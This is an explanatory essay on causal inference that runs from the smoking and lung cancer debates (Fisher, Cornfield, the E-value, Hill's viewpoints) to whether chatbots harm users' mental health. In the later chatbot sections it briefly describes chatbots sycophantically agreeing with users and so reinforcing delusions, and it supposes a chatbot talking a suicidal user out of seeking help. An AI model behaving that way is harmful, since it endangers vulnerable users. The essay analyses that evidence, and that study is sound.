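Fisher's other evidence was Doll and Hill's finding that lung cancer patients were slightly less likely than other smokers to say they inhaled. He obtained the original counts and published them in *Inhaling* (1959). The figures for men were:

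| Most cigarettes smoked per day | Lung cancer patients who inhaled | Other patients who inhaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 7 of 24 (29%) | 17 of 38 (45%) |
| 5–14 | 141 of 208 (68%) | 162 of 242 (67%) |
| 15–24 | 133 of 196 (68%) | 157 of 201 (78%) |
| 25–49 | 96 of 174 (55%) | 74 of 118 (63%) |
| 50 or more | 21 of 45 (47%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |

Inhaling was less common among the lung cancer patients in four of the five groups. Fisher calculated that chance would produce a difference this large only about 1% of the time. He asked sarcastically why the researchers had not also announced their discovery that inhaling prevents lung cancer.

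This was a fair challenge. Fisher also pointed out that heavy smokers were more likely to inhale, so inhalers should have been more common among lung cancer patients even if inhaling itself made no difference. He had reason to complain that Doll and Hill did not ask about inhaling when they wrote to the British doctors, who would have understood the question.

But Fisher went too far in claiming that even equal cancer rates in inhalers and non-inhalers would be "a fair knock-out" for the theory. Some smoke may reach the airways of people who say they don't inhale, and people may mean different things by "inhaling". The apparent protective effect of inhaling was also not confirmed in larger studies. *Lung cancer and smoking*, a 1958 letter in The Spectator, points out that Doll and Hill's 1952 figures, from about 1,400 patients, seemed to show no effect of inhaling either way. According to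 *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006), the Surgeon General's committee noted in 1964 that risk rose with inhalation in almost every study with adequate data. Fisher had asked for this research, and had accepted that a strong association with inhaling would fit the view that smoke causes cancer.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

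In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues, including Hammond and Wynder, published a reply that applied to any hidden factor. They calculated how common such a factor would have to be among smokers to explain their higher rate of lung cancer. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls this the first and arguably the most successful use of sensitivity analysis, which tests how far a conclusion depends on its assumptions.

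Suppose that smoking has no effect and that a hidden factor, such as a gene, causes lung cancer. Let *a* be the risk in people with the factor and *b* the lower risk in people without it. A share *p*₁ of smokers and a smaller share *p*₀ of non-smokers have the factor. Then:

smokers' risk = *p*₁*a* + (1 − *p*₁)*b*

non-smokers' risk = *p*₀*a* + (1 − *p*₀)*b*

Now multiply the non-smokers' risk by *p*₁/*p*₀, the number of times as common the factor is in smokers:

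(*p*₁/*p*₀) × non-smokers' risk = *p*₁*a* + (*p*₁/*p*₀ − *p*₁)*b*

Suppose smoking has no effect on lung cancer, and smokers get it more often only because a hidden factor that raises the risk is more common among them. Let *p*₁ be the proportion of smokers who have the factor and *p*₀ the proportion of non-smokers who do. Let *r*₁ be the risk of lung cancer for people with the factor and *r*₀ the risk for people without it. The smokers' risk is then *p*₁*r*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*r*₀, and the non-smokers' risk is *p*₀*r*₁ + (1 − *p*₀)*r*₀. Multiplying the non-smokers' risk by *p*₁/*p*₀ gives *p*₁*r*₁ + (*p*₁/*p*₀ − *p*₁)*r*₀. The first term is the same as in the smokers' risk, and the second is at least as large as the smokers' second term because *p*₁/*p*₀ is greater than 1. The smokers' risk therefore cannot be more than *p*₁/*p*₀ times the non-smokers' risk. If smokers have nine times the risk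 of lung cancer, the factor must be at least nine times as common among them.

If 10% of non-smokers had the gene, at least 90% of smokers would have to carry it to explain the result. If 12% of non-smokers had it, the gene could not explain the result, because more than 100% of smokers would have to carry it. A gene nine times as common in smokers would be enough only if people without it never got lung cancer. If the gene multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 20 and 5% of non-smokers had it, 87% of smokers would have to carry it, which is 17 times the share among non-smokers.

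A simpler argument sets a minimum for the gene's effect on cancer. If people with the gene have risk *a* and people without it have risk *b*, the smokers' average risk cannot be higher than *a* and the non-smokers' cannot be lower than *b*, so the relative risk cannot exceed *a*/*b*. A gene that explained a ninefold risk would therefore have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least nine. Poole notes in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* that later writers often credit Cornfield's team with this result too, although others proved it afterwards.

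Lung cancer death rates rose with the amount smoked, so a gene that caused both smoking and lung cancer would have to be more common in heavier smokers. The heaviest smokers among the British doctors died of lung cancer at 24 times the non-smokers' rate, so the gene would have to be at least 24 times as common in them as in non-smokers. It would also have to be rarer in people who quit smoking than in those who continued. And a population's genes hardly change in forty years, so genes could not explain why lung cancer had become so much more common. Fisher attributed that increase partly to better diagnosis and the growth of cities.

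Bradford Hill made the same point without algebra. He argued that any other environmental explanation would need "some feature of life so intimately linked with cigarette smoking" that researchers should easily detect it (quoted in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*).

### Bad temper and heart disease

One of Cornfield's co-authors, Abraham Lilienfeld, looked for such a feature in people's personalities. He compared 903 smokers with 903 non-smokers. The neurotic trait most strongly linked with smoking was feeling "very often" like smashing things for no good reason, which 18 smokers and 7 non-smokers reported. This feeling was 2.6 times as common in smokers, so it could not account for a relative risk of lung cancer above 2.6.

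Smokers died of coronary heart disease at only about 1.7 times the non-smokers' rate. Lilienfeld thought a trait like bad temper might explain that. Poole uses differences instead of ratios to show that it could not. In Hammond and Horn's study, about 3.2% of smokers and 1.9% of non-smokers died of coronary heart disease in 44 months, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. Bad temper was only 1.2 points more common in Lilienfeld's smokers than in his non-smokers. Even if every bad-tempered person had died of heart disease and nobody else had, the difference in death rates would have been only 1.2 points.

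Poole suspects that researchers were slow to agree that smoking causes heart disease partly because they overlooked this argument. The Surgeon General did not call smoking a cause of heart disease without qualification until 1979. A modest relative risk can therefore reflect a real effect, and when the outcome is common, the absolute difference in risk may rule out explanations that the ratio cannot.

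### Tests with twins and genes

Twins offer a more direct test of Fisher's idea. If genes explain the link between smoking and lung cancer, an identical twin who smokes should be no more likely to get lung cancer than their non-smoking twin. Identical pairs in which only one twin smokes are uncommon, and few of them include someone with lung cancer, so the test needs large registries and decades of follow-up. One Swedish study that IARC describes surveyed 10,945 same-sex pairs in 1961 and tracked deaths among them until 1997.

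Jacob Hjelmborg and colleagues combined Nordic registries covering 115,407 twins in *Lung cancer, genetic predisposition and smoking* (2017). In identical pairs where only one twin had ever smoked, the twin who had smoked developed lung cancer at 5.4 times the rate of the other (confidence interval 2.1 to 14.0). In fraternal pairs, the ratio was 5.0 (3.2 to 7.9). If shared genes explained the link between smoking and lung cancer, as Fisher proposed, the ratio should have been close to 1 in identical twins and higher in fraternal ones.

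The comparison also controls for much of what twins share in childhood, such as poverty or parents who smoke. It cannot rule out every common cause, because something must have led one twin to smoke and not the other, and that might also affect the risk of disease. The ratio of about 5 is lower than in many earlier studies, but it combines former and light smokers with heavy ones.

Geneticists eventually found a gene variant of the sort Fisher had in mind. In 2008, three teams reported that a common variant on chromosome 15, among genes for the receptors that respond to nicotine, was linked to lung cancer. Each copy raises the odds by about 30%, so people with two copies have about 1.7 times the odds of people with none. Smokers who carry the variant also smoke about one more cigarette a day for each copy.

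The variant is much too weak to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker had any, it could produce a relative risk of only about 1.7. Later studies found little or no additional risk in carriers who had never smoked, so the variant seems to cause cancer mainly in people who smoke. Because people inherit the variant by chance, carriers are somewhat like people randomly assigned to smoke more heavily in a trial. Jha accepts that genes affect who falls ill, but not that this makes smoking less important.

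### The E-value

Cornfield's inequality sets a minimum for one of the hidden factor's two associations while allowing the other to be as strong as anyone likes. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, worked out a limit that uses both. If a hidden factor is *x* times as common in exposed people and multiplies the risk of the outcome by *y*, the largest relative risk it can create is

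*xy* / (*x* + *y* − 1)

Suppose a gene exactly meets both minimum conditions for Hammond and Horn's relative risk of 10.73, so that *x* and *y* are both 10.73. The gene could then create a relative risk of at most 5.63, and smoking would still have to multiply the risk by at least 10.73 / 5.63, or 1.91. The formula also covers several hidden factors acting together.

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned this into a single number, the E-value. It is the strength that both associations need, if they are equal, to explain a result away completely. Setting *x* and *y* equal and solving for them gives

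E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a relative risk of 10, the E-value is 10 + √90, or about 19.5. To explain all of that risk, a hidden factor would have to be about 19.5 times as common in smokers as in nonsmokers and also multiply the risk of lung cancer by about 19.5. If either association is weaker, the other must be stronger.

The chatbot studies usually report odds ratios. For outcomes that affect between 15% and 85% of people, a rough correction is to take the square root of the odds ratio before using the formula. An odds ratio of 1.3 becomes 1.14, which gives an E-value of about 1.5. The last column gives the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect.

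| Association | Estimate (95% interval) | E-value | E-value for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and lung cancer, Hammond and Horn | Relative risk 10.73 (8.02–14.36) | 20.95 | 15.5 |
| Chatbot use several times a day and elevated psychosis risk, Buck and Maheux | Odds ratio 2.56 (1.71–3.83) | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Daily AI use and at least moderate depressive symptoms, Perlis and colleagues | Odds ratio 1.29 (1.15–1.46) | 1.5 | 1.4 |

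The square root only approximates the relative risk. If 20% of non-users had depressive symptoms, as assumed earlier, the relative risk for daily AI users would be about 1.22 and the E-value about 1.7.

Loneliness could plausibly be strong enough to explain that result. In the student survey, companion chatbot users were 1.7 times as likely to be lonely as similar students. Studies that follow people over time suggest that loneliness roughly doubles the risk of later depression. Together, these figures could create a relative risk of up to 1.7 × 2 / (1.7 + 2 − 1), or 1.26. This does not prove that loneliness explains the result, because people who use any AI tool daily may be much less lonely than companion users. Still, the explanation doesn't depend on an improbable gene, as the one proposed for smoking did. Earlier depression could also explain the result, since people who have been depressed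 before are much more likely to be depressed again.

The same caution applies to apparent benefits. If chatbot users had 0.8 times the usual risk of depression, the formula would use 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, and the E-value would be 1.8. Chatbots might look helpful only because their users were already better off or had more friends.

A low E-value does not show that an effect is absent, and VanderWeele and Ding warn against treating weak evidence for an effect as evidence that there is none. The relative risk of 1.7 for smoking and coronary heart disease has an E-value of only 2.8, yet smoking causes heart disease. An E-value also doesn't measure how likely it is that a confounder of that strength exists. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) tries to address this by working with probabilities.

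A high E-value also does not protect against errors other than confounding. Only a fairly strong confounder could explain Buck and Maheux's result, but suspicious thoughts may have led people to use chatbots more, and the E-value formula does not account for this reverse causation. To avoid both problems, researchers need a comparison in which people's health did not determine how much they used a chatbot.

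### When access changes for everyone

A natural experiment provides such a comparison without researchers assigning people to groups. Something unrelated to users' health, such as a power failure or a court order, changes how much they use a chatbot. Researchers then compare the people affected with similar people who weren't.

The usual calculation is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a country blocks a chatbot for a month and its users' average loneliness score rises from 40 to 43. In a neighbouring country without a block, users' average score rises from 41 to 42. The estimated effect of the block is 3 − 1, or 2 points. Constant differences between the two groups don't bias this estimate, because the calculation compares each group with its own earlier score. But it assumes that, without the block, both groups' scores would have risen by the same 1 point. This is more credible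 if the scores moved in parallel for months beforehand.

Several real events could serve this purpose:

| Event | Possible comparison | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Outages lasting hours | The same users on similar days without an outage | Nothing else unusual happened that day |
| Italy's block on ChatGPT, April 2023 | Italians and people in neighbouring countries | Their health would have changed in parallel |
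| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, November 2025 | Users just under and just over 18 | The two groups differ only in access |
| OpenAI's withdrawals of GPT-4o, August 2025 and February 2026 | GPT-4o users and users of other models | Their health would have changed in parallel |

Chatbot outages are close to random, but they end too soon to reveal much about depression or loneliness. They could show whether people in a crisis seek other help, for example if calls to helplines rise during an outage, though some people would switch to a rival chatbot instead.

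Italy's block lasted about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get round blocks. An effect on psychosis would have been almost impossible to detect. At the rate assumed earlier, Italy's 59 million people would have about 1,130 first episodes in four weeks. Suppose that 5% of the population were heavy users, which is far too many for 2023, that heavy use doubled the risk, and that the block stopped half of the heavy users. There would be about 27 fewer episodes, but chance alone can easily change the total by 60.

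The Character.AI ban is more promising because it has no end date and its age limit creates two very similar groups. Someone aged 17 years and 11 months is much like someone two months older. But many people also leave school or move from children's to adult mental health services at 18, so researchers should check whether the two groups differed before the ban. They would also need to know how many teenagers lied about their age or moved to another companion app. If most did, a finding of no effect would show only that the ban had not reduced their exposure.

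OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, but restored it for paying users within days after many complained. The change was therefore no longer imposed on everyone, because the people most attached to GPT-4o could choose to return to it. By the final withdrawal in February 2026, only about 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to OpenAI. Those users are a good group for studying attachment, but an effect on them might not apply to anyone else. They could also keep talking to a newer model, so studying the withdrawal would show the effect of changing models, not of giving up chatbots.

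### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, applied difference-in-differences to Reddit posts. They collected 47,923 posts by 10,643 people from a forum about Replika. To identify actual users, they found 3,451 people who had used the phrases "my Replika" or "my Rep". They compared what each person wrote anywhere on Reddit in the year before and the year after first posting or commenting in a Replika forum.

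The researchers compared Replika users with three groups: people who used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, people who used voice assistants such as Amazon Alexa, and people who had not posted about AI assistants at all. They matched people by their estimated likelihood of using Replika, based on their earlier behaviour. Comparing Replika users with general chatbot users helps to separate the effect of using a companion chatbot from the effect of using any chatbot.

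Replika users wrote more about grief and about other people than the comparison groups did, but their language showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In interviews, 18 users of companion chatbots said the chatbots gave them emotional support and practice for real conversations, but they also described over-reliance and withdrawal from others.

This is stronger evidence than a single survey because it covers the same people over two years and does not rely on their memories. But unlike an outage or a block, it is not a natural experiment, because people chose when to join a Replika forum. Someone may join just after a bereavement, and the researchers could not have used their posts from the previous year to match them with someone about to suffer the same loss. The increase in language about grief fits this explanation fairly well.

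A user's first post may also come long after their first use. A person might talk to Replika happily for a year and join a forum only when something goes wrong. In February 2023, for example, Replika stopped its characters from taking part in erotic role-play, and many users went online to protest. Distress in their later posts could reflect the loss of a companion they liked. Finally, people who find a sympathetic forum may write more about loneliness without having become lonelier, because they are more open about feelings they already had.

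### Distress when a chatbot disappears

Some users described their reaction as grief when Replika changed its characters and when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Their distress shows that they valued or depended on what they lost, but it does not show that the chatbots had harmed them. People also grieve when a dog dies or a trusted therapist retires, and nobody infers that the dog or the therapist was bad for them.

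Physical withdrawal is also a poor guide to whether something is harmful. Smokers feel worse at first when they quit but are better off in the long run, whereas people who need insulin for diabetes become dangerously ill without it.

Sudden withdrawal also complicates natural experiments, because it has its own effect on health, separate from the effect of lower use. A person who loses a companion overnight may suffer in a way that someone who gradually lost interest would not. If scores worsened in the month after a ban, the chatbot might have been helping people, or its sudden loss might have distressed them even though using it was harmful.

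Following people for longer after they lost access to a chatbot could help to show whether it had been making them lonelier or helping them. If it had been making them lonelier, their loneliness should rise at first and then fall below its original level, compared with that of people who kept access. If it had been helping, their loneliness should stay higher until they found another source of support. A return to the original level would suggest that the chatbot had made little lasting difference, although some harm might remain after people stopped using it. Researchers would need measurements from before people lost access and for at least several months afterwards, including from people who did not complain online about losing it.

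## How separate studies became a verdict

In 1957 a study group from two American health charities and two government research institutes concluded that smoking caused lung cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt", and the Surgeon General blamed smoking in official statements that year and in 1959. Parascandola and colleagues recount that when health organisations pressed President Kennedy's administration to act in 1961, officials replied that experts still disagreed about how much lung cancer smoking caused. Settling the question required a verdict from people whom both sides would find hard to dismiss.

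### The British report of 1962

In 1956, Britain's Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for senior doctors, declined to make a statement about smoking. Its president assumed every doctor already knew of Doll and Hill's work, and doubted that advising the public was the College's job. His successor, Robert Platt, disagreed. According to Berridge, a College committee met nine times between 1959 and 1961.

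The College had asked for a report on both smoking and air pollution, but the committee left pollution out because it thought the evidence was of a different kind and that a section on pollution might distract readers from smoking. The second reason was about persuasion, and the omission made it harder for readers to compare two possible causes of the same disease.

The report came out in March 1962 and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. It also proposed seven measures for the government to consider, including higher taxes and limits on advertising. The College did not explain how it decided which associations were causal, so it is hard to tell why it blamed smoking for lung cancer but not for other cancers.

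### Choosing the American committee

Surgeon General Luther Terry announced an American committee in June 1962, partly because of the British report, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. He started with a list of about 150 scientists. Medical associations, health charities, government agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' lobby group, could each strike out any name without giving a reason.

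The list excluded anyone who had taken a public position on smoking and health, which ruled out Hammond and Wynder. Donald Shopland, who worked for the committee, told the Cancer History Project that the rule "pretty much eliminated anybody who had done any work" on the subject. Of the ten members Terry chose, one was an epidemiologist and one a statistician, although most of the important evidence was epidemiological. Even the staff had to appear neutral, and the executive director, Herman Kraybill, lost his post after telling a journalist that the evidence pointed to a danger.

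These rules kept some experts off the committee, but they also made its verdict harder to attack, because the industry had been able to reject any member. The same rules would work less well for chatbots. They would exclude Østergaard, Pierre and Torous, and because the field is so young, most people who know the evidence well have already discussed it in public.

The committee worked from November 1962 to January 1964. It reviewed about 7,000 papers and had help from 155 consultants, according to its chapter *Conduct of the Study*. Individual members assessed the studies first, followed by a subcommittee and then all ten members. They asked whether each study was sound and whether its conclusions followed from its data. For example, they rejected two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no additional deaths among its workers, who smoked heavily. The company had compared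 its workers with the general public, which includes people too ill to work, and had not recorded who smoked.

### The five criteria

The Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health, in *Criteria for Judgment*, wrote that statistics alone "cannot establish proof of a causal relationship". It used five criteria to judge whether an association was causal, and considered none of them sufficient alone. It applied them most fully to lung cancer, in the chapter *Cancer*:

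| Criterion | Question | Finding for lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Smokers had more lung cancer in all seven cohort studies and nearly every case-control study |
| Strength | How much higher is the risk? | Cigarette smokers died of it at 10.8 times the non-smokers' rate |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with this disease in particular? | The ratio was far higher than for most other diseases |
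| Timing | Does the exposure come first? | Smoking began long before diagnosis, and nothing suggested that the tumours had started earlier |
| Coherence | Does a causal explanation fit what else is known? | It fitted the rise in deaths, the difference between men and women, the dose-response relationship and the autopsies |

The ratio of 10.8 combines the seven cohort studies, whose separate ratios ranged from 4.9 to 20.2. The committee did not combine the case-control studies, but Parascandola and colleagues combined 25 of them in 2006 and got an odds ratio of 5.43 (95% interval 4.82 to 6.11). This is about half the cohort figure, and chance does not explain the difference, because the top of the interval is well below 10.8. One likely reason is that the cohort figure covers only current cigarette smokers, while the case-control figure covers smokers in general. Another is that the hospital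 controls included people whom smoking had made ill. The narrow interval makes the case-control studies look more consistent than they were, since their separate odds ratios ranged from 0.8 to 35.4.

Some of the evidence seemed to weaken the case against cigarettes. Tobacco smoke and tar had failed to produce lung cancer in animals, except possibly in dogs. City dwellers also had more lung cancer than country people, which critics attributed to air pollution. But Stocks had found that the ratio of urban to rural lung cancer fell from 2.3 among non-smokers to about 1 among heavy smokers, and in both places smokers had much more lung cancer than non-smokers. The committee concluded that something else in cities might also cause lung cancer, which did not rule out cigarettes as a cause.

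It also considered Fisher's theory of a shared genetic cause. Besides using Cornfield's inequality, it objected that the theory required many unlikely coincidences.

The members argued at length over whether to call smoking a "factor", a "determinant" or a "cause". They chose "cause" because it was the ordinary word for an agent that has a real effect on a disease, and added that none of them meant it in an absolute sense. *The 2014 Surgeon General's Report* (Alberg, Shopland and Cummings, 2014) summarises the verdict as applying to lung cancer in men, because most of the evidence was about men.

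### Cancers the committee did not blame on smoking

The committee reached different verdicts on other cancers. The case-control figures here are again Parascandola and colleagues' own calculations:

| Cancer | Case-control odds ratio | Cohort mortality ratio | Called causal in 1964? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 5.43 | 10.8 | Yes |
| Larynx | 4.52 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Oesophagus | 2.38 | 3.4 | No |
| Bladder | 2.28 | 1.9 | No |

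A second Surgeon General's report, in 1982, concluded that smoking also causes cancer of the oesophagus, for which the odds ratio had by then reached 3.11. It still did not reach that conclusion for bladder cancer, for which the odds ratio was 2.02. Scientists now accept that smoking causes all four cancers. The committees therefore did not wrongly blame smoking for any of them, but they failed to identify it as a cause of bladder cancer for at least 18 years.

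The committees did not apply their criteria evenly. In 1964 the committee discussed timing and specificity only for lung cancer. Consistency seems to have counted for little, since the committee blamed smoking for cancer of the larynx in 1964, when 14 of 17 studies linked the two, but bladder cancer was still not blamed on smoking in 1982, when 16 of 18 studies showed a link. Strength and coherence mattered more. Every cancer that the committees blamed on smoking had an odds ratio above 3 and supporting evidence from human tissue, and the others had neither.

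The committees never formally required an odds ratio of 3, and six judgements are too few to establish such a rule. Still, committees that judged the same way would not accept an association as weak as the odds ratio of 1.29 that Perlis and colleagues found between daily AI use and depressive symptoms. That caution would guard against wrongly blaming chatbots for harm, but it could also delay recognition of a real effect, as it did for bladder cancer.

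### Hill's nine viewpoints

A year after the American report, *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) set out nine "viewpoints" for judging whether an association is causal. Hill kept the committee's five criteria, separated dose-response and plausibility from coherence, and added experiment and analogy.

Hill used surgical patients to show that consistent results can still be wrong. Suppose researchers ask people with perforated ulcers and people with hernias whether they have had a recent crisis at home. Someone whose marriage has just ended can postpone a hernia operation, but not treatment for a perforated ulcer. The ulcer patients will therefore report more crises even if crises do not cause ulcers, and repeating the study will give the same wrong answer. Ten more one-off surveys of chatbot users and depression would have a similar problem. Hill gave more weight to agreement between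 studies of different designs.

He did not think researchers should insist on plausibility, because it depends on what biologists know at the time. One nineteenth-century essayist thought it absurd to suppose that vermin on a ship could give passengers typhus, which lice do spread.

Hill warned against turning the viewpoints into "hard-and-fast rules of evidence". No single viewpoint could settle whether an association was causal, and none was indispensable. He meant them to help researchers judge whether any other explanation was as likely as cause and effect. Tests of statistical significance could not establish this, and he complained that researchers too often treated "no significant difference" as "no difference".

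Many later writers nevertheless called the viewpoints "criteria", a term that *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* (2026) criticises for narrowing what Hill meant. Hill made no exception for timing, although that paper says he treated it as the one indispensable viewpoint. Such an exception is sensible, because a cause cannot come after its effect. *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence*, from EFSA, the European Union's food safety regulator, also treats the viewpoints as guidelines, not a checklist.

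Specificity has drawn the most criticism. Hill pointed out that milk could spread scarlet fever, diphtheria, tuberculosis and typhoid, so a strict demand for specificity would have wrongly ruled it out as a cause. *Pediatric acute kidney injury and adverse health outcomes* argues that one exposure often has many effects and one disease many causes, so lack of specificity does not undermine a causal claim. It also questions the value of analogy, because anyone with a little imagination can now find one.

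But specificity can still help expose confounding. Suppose heavy chatbot users had broken more bones as children than other people had. Chatbots could not have caused those injuries, so the two groups must have differed in some other way, and that difference might also explain why their mental health differed.

### Two chatbot claims

Researchers already use Hill's viewpoints outside the study of physical disease. For example, *Does regular engagement with arts and creative activities improve adolescent mental health* (2025) applies them even though each probably affects the other. The table applies Hill's viewpoints to two claims about chatbots. In the table, "missing" means nobody has done a suitable study, and "negative" means researchers looked for an effect and did not find one.

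| Viewpoint | Chatbots worsen delusions in people already ill | Chatbots cause depression in ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Missing: no study has compared similar patients with and without chatbots | Weak: an odds ratio of 1.29 |
| Consistency | Some support: similar cases in Denmark and the United States, with similar weaknesses | Mixed: a positive survey, but no clear harm in studies with better designs |
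| Specificity | Missing | Little use, because depression has many causes |
| Timing | Some support: in a few logs, the chatbot encourages a belief before the patient reaches hospital | Negative over less than seven months, missing over years |
| Dose-response | Missing for patients, though chatbots' replies got worse in longer conversations | Negative: no steady rise among daily users |
| Plausibility | Fairly strong: chatbots often agree with users, and agreement can strengthen beliefs | Possible, but so is a benefit |
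| Coherence | Some support, although delusions have always absorbed new technology | Missing: nobody has separated chatbots from older trends in depression |
| Experiment | Nearly missing: one relapse, when much else had also changed | Negative for a friendlier manner over four weeks, missing for years of heavy use |
| Analogy | Delusions that one person picks up from another | Social media, whose effects researchers also dispute |

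For delusions, most of the important evidence is missing. Nobody has shown, for example, that patients recover more slowly when a chatbot agrees with them. The existing evidence mostly points towards harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes clinicians seeing a minority of users drift towards delusions over days or weeks. Psychiatrists would also worry about a relative who kept telling a patient that his delusions were true, and would ask the relative to stop without waiting for a trial. Chatbots therefore probably make some patients worse, but nobody knows how many, or by how much.

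Researchers have studied depression more thoroughly and found less evidence that chatbots cause it. Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice, according to the review by Diel and colleagues discussed below. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This result and the emulated trial by Perlis and colleagues make it unlikely that ordinary use causes a large average increase in depression within a few months, though heavier or longer use might.

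### What recent reviews conclude

Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, wrote the review of 119 papers mentioned earlier in connection with sycophancy. It is the most thorough attempt so far to gather the evidence, but a scoping review maps what researchers have studied and does not try to estimate the size of an effect. The papers fell into five groups:

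| Subject | Papers | Main type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Arguments and commentary, with no new data |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Tests of chatbots' replies (18 papers) |
| Relying on chatbots for thinking | 15 | A mixture, including three experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | One-off studies of correlations (19 papers) |
| AI psychosis | 7 | Arguments and commentary (6 papers) |

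The review's list of 22 types of harm comes entirely from the first group. It includes breaches of privacy, misuse of conversations for marketing and an oversupply of chatbots, so it is a list of people's worries rather than of demonstrated harms. As with sycophancy, it is unclear how often these harms occur or how much they affect users. Diel and colleagues found the best evidence for harm to thinking skills. A few experiments suggest that people do worse on later tasks after letting a chatbot do the work.

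Research on dependence also has a measurement problem. In one survey of 1,000 users, 76% scored as lightly to moderately dependent. With a share that high, the questionnaire may be measuring ordinary enthusiasm. Diel and colleagues note that nobody has checked such scales against a clinical diagnosis.

The review deliberately left out papers about benefits, so it cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good. It also did not grade the quality of individual studies. The review reports that its searches found no randomised trials of harm, although it includes the trial by Fang and colleagues. The searches ended in November 2025, so they missed the Vanderbilt records and much of the other research from 2026. Some of the gaps the review describes are now smaller, but there is still no comparison group for psychosis.

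*Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) reviews emotional relationships with chatbots. It argues that warm, agreeable replies lead people to treat a chatbot as a companion, which can create a feedback loop between user and chatbot that reinforces distress or false beliefs. It recommends that companies present chatbots as tools that support human relationships rather than replace them.

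Their paper interprets existing research and does not measure how often the loop occurs. They say that little is known about long-term effects and that some of their proposed mechanisms are untested. They also report benefits, including short-term reductions in loneliness and a national randomised trial in which a chatbot experts had adapted for treatment reduced depression and anxiety.

Much of this caution disappeared in the news coverage. An article by Harrison Dupré (2026) was headlined "The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms, New Research Finds". The paper it covered is new, but contains no new data on whether chatbots cause harm.

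### Science, courts and regulators

Scientists can leave a question open while the evidence is unclear, but a court has to decide for one side or the other. In most civil cases, the person suing must show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard that English lawyers call the balance of probabilities.

In a lawsuit over an illness, the plaintiff must prove both general causation, that the exposure can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation, that it did so in this person. If heavy chatbot use multiplied the risk of suicide by 1.5, it would account for one-third of suicides among heavy users, by the earlier formula (RR − 1) / RR. General causation would then be true, but from the statistics alone, chatbot use would probably not have caused a given heavy user's suicide.

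The share of exposed people's cases attributed to the exposure passes one-half only when the relative risk is above 2, so some American courts have asked for evidence of a doubled risk. This test is crude because an exposure can also make an illness begin earlier in people who would have developed it anyway, and the calculation may not count those cases. Evidence about the individual can also change the answer. The case against a chatbot is much stronger than the average figure suggests if logs show that it talked someone out of calling for help an hour before he died, and weaker if they show that he had planned his death before he used it.

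A court also has to decide whether the company did anything wrong, such as ignoring a known danger. The verdicts against social media companies therefore do not settle the scientific question of how much harm their products cause.

Governments also have to decide whether to act, and they can accept that something is harmful and still do little about it. After the 1962 report, a British minister told tobacco manufacturers that the government accepted the science but opposed compulsion. Governments can also act before scientists are sure. Hill thought slight evidence could justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, and fair evidence could justify replacing an industrial oil. He wanted very strong evidence before anyone made people give up cigarettes they enjoyed.

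A simple calculation shows why the standard should vary. Let *p* be the probability that a chatbot feature is harmful. Let *B* be the net good that a restriction would do if the feature is harmful, and *C* the net damage it would do if the feature is harmless. On average, the restriction does more good than damage when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose a reminder to take a break at night would do 10 units of good if late-night use is harmful, and 1 unit of damage, through annoyance, if it isn't. The reminder is worth having if the probability of harm is above about 9%. If a complete ban would do 10 units of good if late-night use is harmful and 30 units of damage if it isn't, the probability would have to be above 75%. These numbers are invented, and people would disagree about the real values, especially the value of the comfort that lonely people get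 from chatbots.

### Acting on less evidence

Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argue in Science that research on digital harms is too slow to be useful. By the time researchers have tested a product, it may have changed. Governments then lack the evidence to regulate, and companies have little reason to pay for more research. Orben and Matias propose an alternative called "minimum viable evidence", which a University of Cambridge article describes.

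Researchers usually have to show that a technology causes harm before anyone tests a remedy. Orben and Matias want researchers to study harms and test remedies at the same time. A panel would decide how much evidence of harm is enough to start testing a remedy. Its members could be people affected by the technology, other members of the public or a "science court" of experts who make quick assessments. The panel would ask for less evidence if a company obstructed independent research or hid its own safety tests. Orben and Matias also propose public registries where people could report harm.

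Testing a remedy can provide evidence of harm, as the Lung Health Study did for smoking. For example, a company could randomly assign some heavy chatbot users to get a reminder after two hours. If the reminders cut their use and they then slept better and felt less lonely than the heavy users who got no reminder, long sessions had probably been harming them.

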